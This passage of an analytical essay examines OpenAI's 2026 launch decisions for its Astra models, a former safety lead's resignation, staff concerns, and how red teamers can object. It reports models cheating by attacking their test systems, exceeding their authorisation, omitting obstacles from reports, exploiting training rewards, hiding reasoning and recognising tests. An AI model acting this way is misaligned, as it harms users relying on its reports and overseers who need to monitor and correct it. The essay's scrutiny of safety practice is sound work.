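Sixteen months later, OpenAI acted before launch when early tests suggested that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the early test results and the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

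Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

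Meanwhile, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

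These are large improvements, although a test modelled on the July attack is better at catching a repeat of it than at catching something new. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, even though it also reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

On the day of the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it wasn't confident enough about safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go ahead. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock-market listings that might break records. But OpenAI had already accepted a delay of several weeks, so the planned listing doesn't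 show that money decided the matter.

In its two main posts about the release, OpenAI did not say who approved it or mention any disagreement among staff. It also gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the safety work delayed the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation, and did not report well enough to users on its work.

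Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, and the agent can't open one of the folders it needs. A lazy agent would give up immediately, while a very persistent one might look for a colleague's password. Training a model to keep going when it meets obstacles can therefore make it more useful but also more likely to act outside its scope. A company that measured only how many tasks the model finished would have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

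The agent should usually try the alternatives it has permission to use, then stop and tell the user which figures are missing. If it hands over the report without mentioning the gap, the user may rely on a wrong total.

Jain's published remarks contain no figures, such as how often the model exceeded its authorisation or what rate would have been acceptable. It is also unclear when the researchers first noticed the problem and who made the final decision. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Jain described higher levels of deception, but the outlet is small, and the remarks quoted by NPR and CBS News don't include that claim. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

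GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than that cancelled version, since the system card compares it with the older GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz is pessimistic about the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more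 signs of recognising when it was being tested.

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned about a month after Astra's release. On 3 October, The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

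Robinson mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this makes failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. He would like AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and enough planning time that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks companies need new science before they build much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model behaves safely when people aren't watching.

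OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and its efforts to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

Robinson saw more launches from the inside than almost any other critic, and he published his criticism under his own name. Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, called the core of his critique "substantial and correct" in a response that Mowshowitz reproduces. But one of Robinson's main examples, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during testing, so it is better evidence about how OpenAI develops models than about how it decides to release them.

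### How much a cancelled launch proves

OpenAI's reply was accurate but limited: the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. In November, OpenAI again cited that decision as an example of how it paces its work. The cancellation is evidence in its favour, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether a less careful company would have done the same.

Suppose a careful company would hold back a model with a fault like this nine times in ten, and a careless company three times in ten. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should be 75 per cent confident that it is careful after seeing it hold the model back. But if politicians and reporters were paying close attention, a careless company might hold the model back six times in ten, and the same decision should then raise confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent.

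People were watching OpenAI when it announced the cancellation in late September. It had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. This makes the cancellation weaker evidence than if OpenAI had cancelled quietly and outsiders had found out a year later, though I don't think it shows that the decision was for appearances.

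A release process can also work at the last stage after failing at earlier ones. If researchers knew in July that a model was exceeding its authority, and the company didn't cancel the launch until September, the company wasted two months in which the modelling team could have tried to fix it. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-6.1 Astra to show whether anything like this happened. Cancelling a launch may even be a mistake if the fault was minor and customers had to keep using a worse model.

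The most useful comparison for a cancelled release would be with models the same company released despite similar findings. If it held back one model and released four others with the same fault, the cancellation looks more like an exception than the company's usual practice. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison, because companies tend to announce their cautious decisions more readily than they explain how close their other decisions were.

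After a company cancels a launch, its staff still have the dangerous model, so withholding it from customers can't prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model apparently more powerful than Mythos that it did not plan to release. The company was not slowing its development work in general.

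### What unnamed staff told Axios

A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, on 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models the companies had not yet released. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* notes that Axios did not name the employees.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises claims from unnamed sources about models that exploit the rewards used to train them and increasingly hide their reasoning. The sources said staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

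OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that its new safety rules might delay some launches. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

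Two dozen sources are a good number for a story like this, and the claims about hidden reasoning fit what OpenAI has published about its own models. The claim about executives is harder to assess because it concerns what some employees fear will happen, and readers can't tell how many of the sources shared that fear, where they worked or whether they had seen a launch decision made. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think the process is adequate.

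### Warning signs in the published record

Readers without inside sources can compare system cards and safety policies to look for some signs that a launch plan has affected how findings were treated, although each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for testing | How many days testers had, compared with earlier launches | Automated tools now do more of the work |
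| A threshold changed after the results | The policy in force when testing began and the one in force at launch | The old threshold measured the wrong thing |
| A finding relabelled as a known limitation | Whether the company earlier treated the same fault as a reason to wait | A repair made the fault much rarer |
| No retest of the final version | Which checkpoint each result comes from | The last changes could not have affected that result |
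| No recorded dissent | Whether the company mentions any objection and its answer | Nobody objected |

Cutting testing time can greatly reduce the chance of finding a fault. Suppose testers come across a certain fault at random times, once every two weeks on average. They have an 86 per cent chance of finding it in four weeks, but only a 39 per cent chance in one. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* reported in May 2025 that companies were taking more shortcuts in safety testing, according to industry experts. One critic it quoted worked for a company that sells safety audits, so he had an interest in more testing, but employees also described tighter schedules.

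The easiest way to judge a change to a threshold is to apply the old and new rules to the same model. If both lead to the same decision, the change mattered little for that launch. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while it assessed Astra, and it had a reasonable explanation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. Comparing the versions is still worthwhile, because a company with a good reason to revise a rule could also use the revision to relax it.

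It is harder to tell when a company has relabelled a finding. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to describe known limitations even when it released small updates. That information helps users, but listing a fault doesn't make it acceptable. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage complains that companies ship models with flaws they already know about. He accepts that some lessons come only from real use, but argues that releasing a known flaw speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. For this reason, the omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2's reports are worth checking. OpenAI would have a good answer if it could show how much rarer these omissions were than in GPT-6.1 Astra.

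GPT-6.2 also shows why the date of a test matters. OpenAI found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it changed which high-risk requests they would refuse, so a reader should look for results from attacks on the adjusted models.

Companies rarely publish dissent before they have to. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after withdrawing the update. In Astra's case, the man who had led the writing of its safety reports publicly condemned the company's approach a month later, but outsiders can't tell from that whether he had objected to the launch.

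### How a red teamer can object

A red teamer who thinks a launch is a mistake should usually begin with a written objection that identifies the checkpoint, the fault and the evidence that would change their mind. In the prescription example, the head of the red team asked for a test of 600 attempts. Marta Lindqvist could approve the test, refuse it or make it a condition of the full release. She could not have acted as easily on an email calling the launch reckless. At OpenAI, a tester with only a strong impression can also cite the company's promise to let such impressions block a launch. Whichever form the objection takes, the decision-maker can still go ahead with the launch.

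If a manager won't pass the objection on, or stops the attacks as the leaders did in the test of weather software, the red teamer can go to someone more senior. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' policies share. At OpenAI, concerns about severe risks can in principle reach the board committee that oversees release decisions, but that route would rarely help with a sycophantic chatbot or a forged prescription.

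Some companies accept anonymous reports. These help most in a large company where many people know about the fault. In a red team of six, a description of the attack may identify who found it, and leaving out details makes the report easier to dismiss.

A red teamer can also speak to an outside evaluator, if the company's rules allow it, though OpenAI's dismissals in October may discourage its staff. They can also go to regulators or legislators. After the Axios report, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, said the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. Anyone considering this should get legal advice first, because their protection may depend on where they work, what they disclose and whom they tell.

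Talking to a reporter anonymously can quickly draw attention to a problem, but readers can't ask an unnamed source which checkpoint they tested or how often the attack worked. The company can answer with a general statement about its commitment to safety, and the source can't correct the statement without risking exposure.

The last option is to resign and speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo did this when he left OpenAI in 2024. He had to refuse an agreement that would have permanently barred him from criticising the company, and he risked losing shares he had already earned. A resignation can put pressure on a company, especially if others may follow. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused some of its work. But someone who resigns can no longer test the next checkpoint or object to its launch,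 and Robinson's replacement will have to write the next safety report without his experience of the previous 12.
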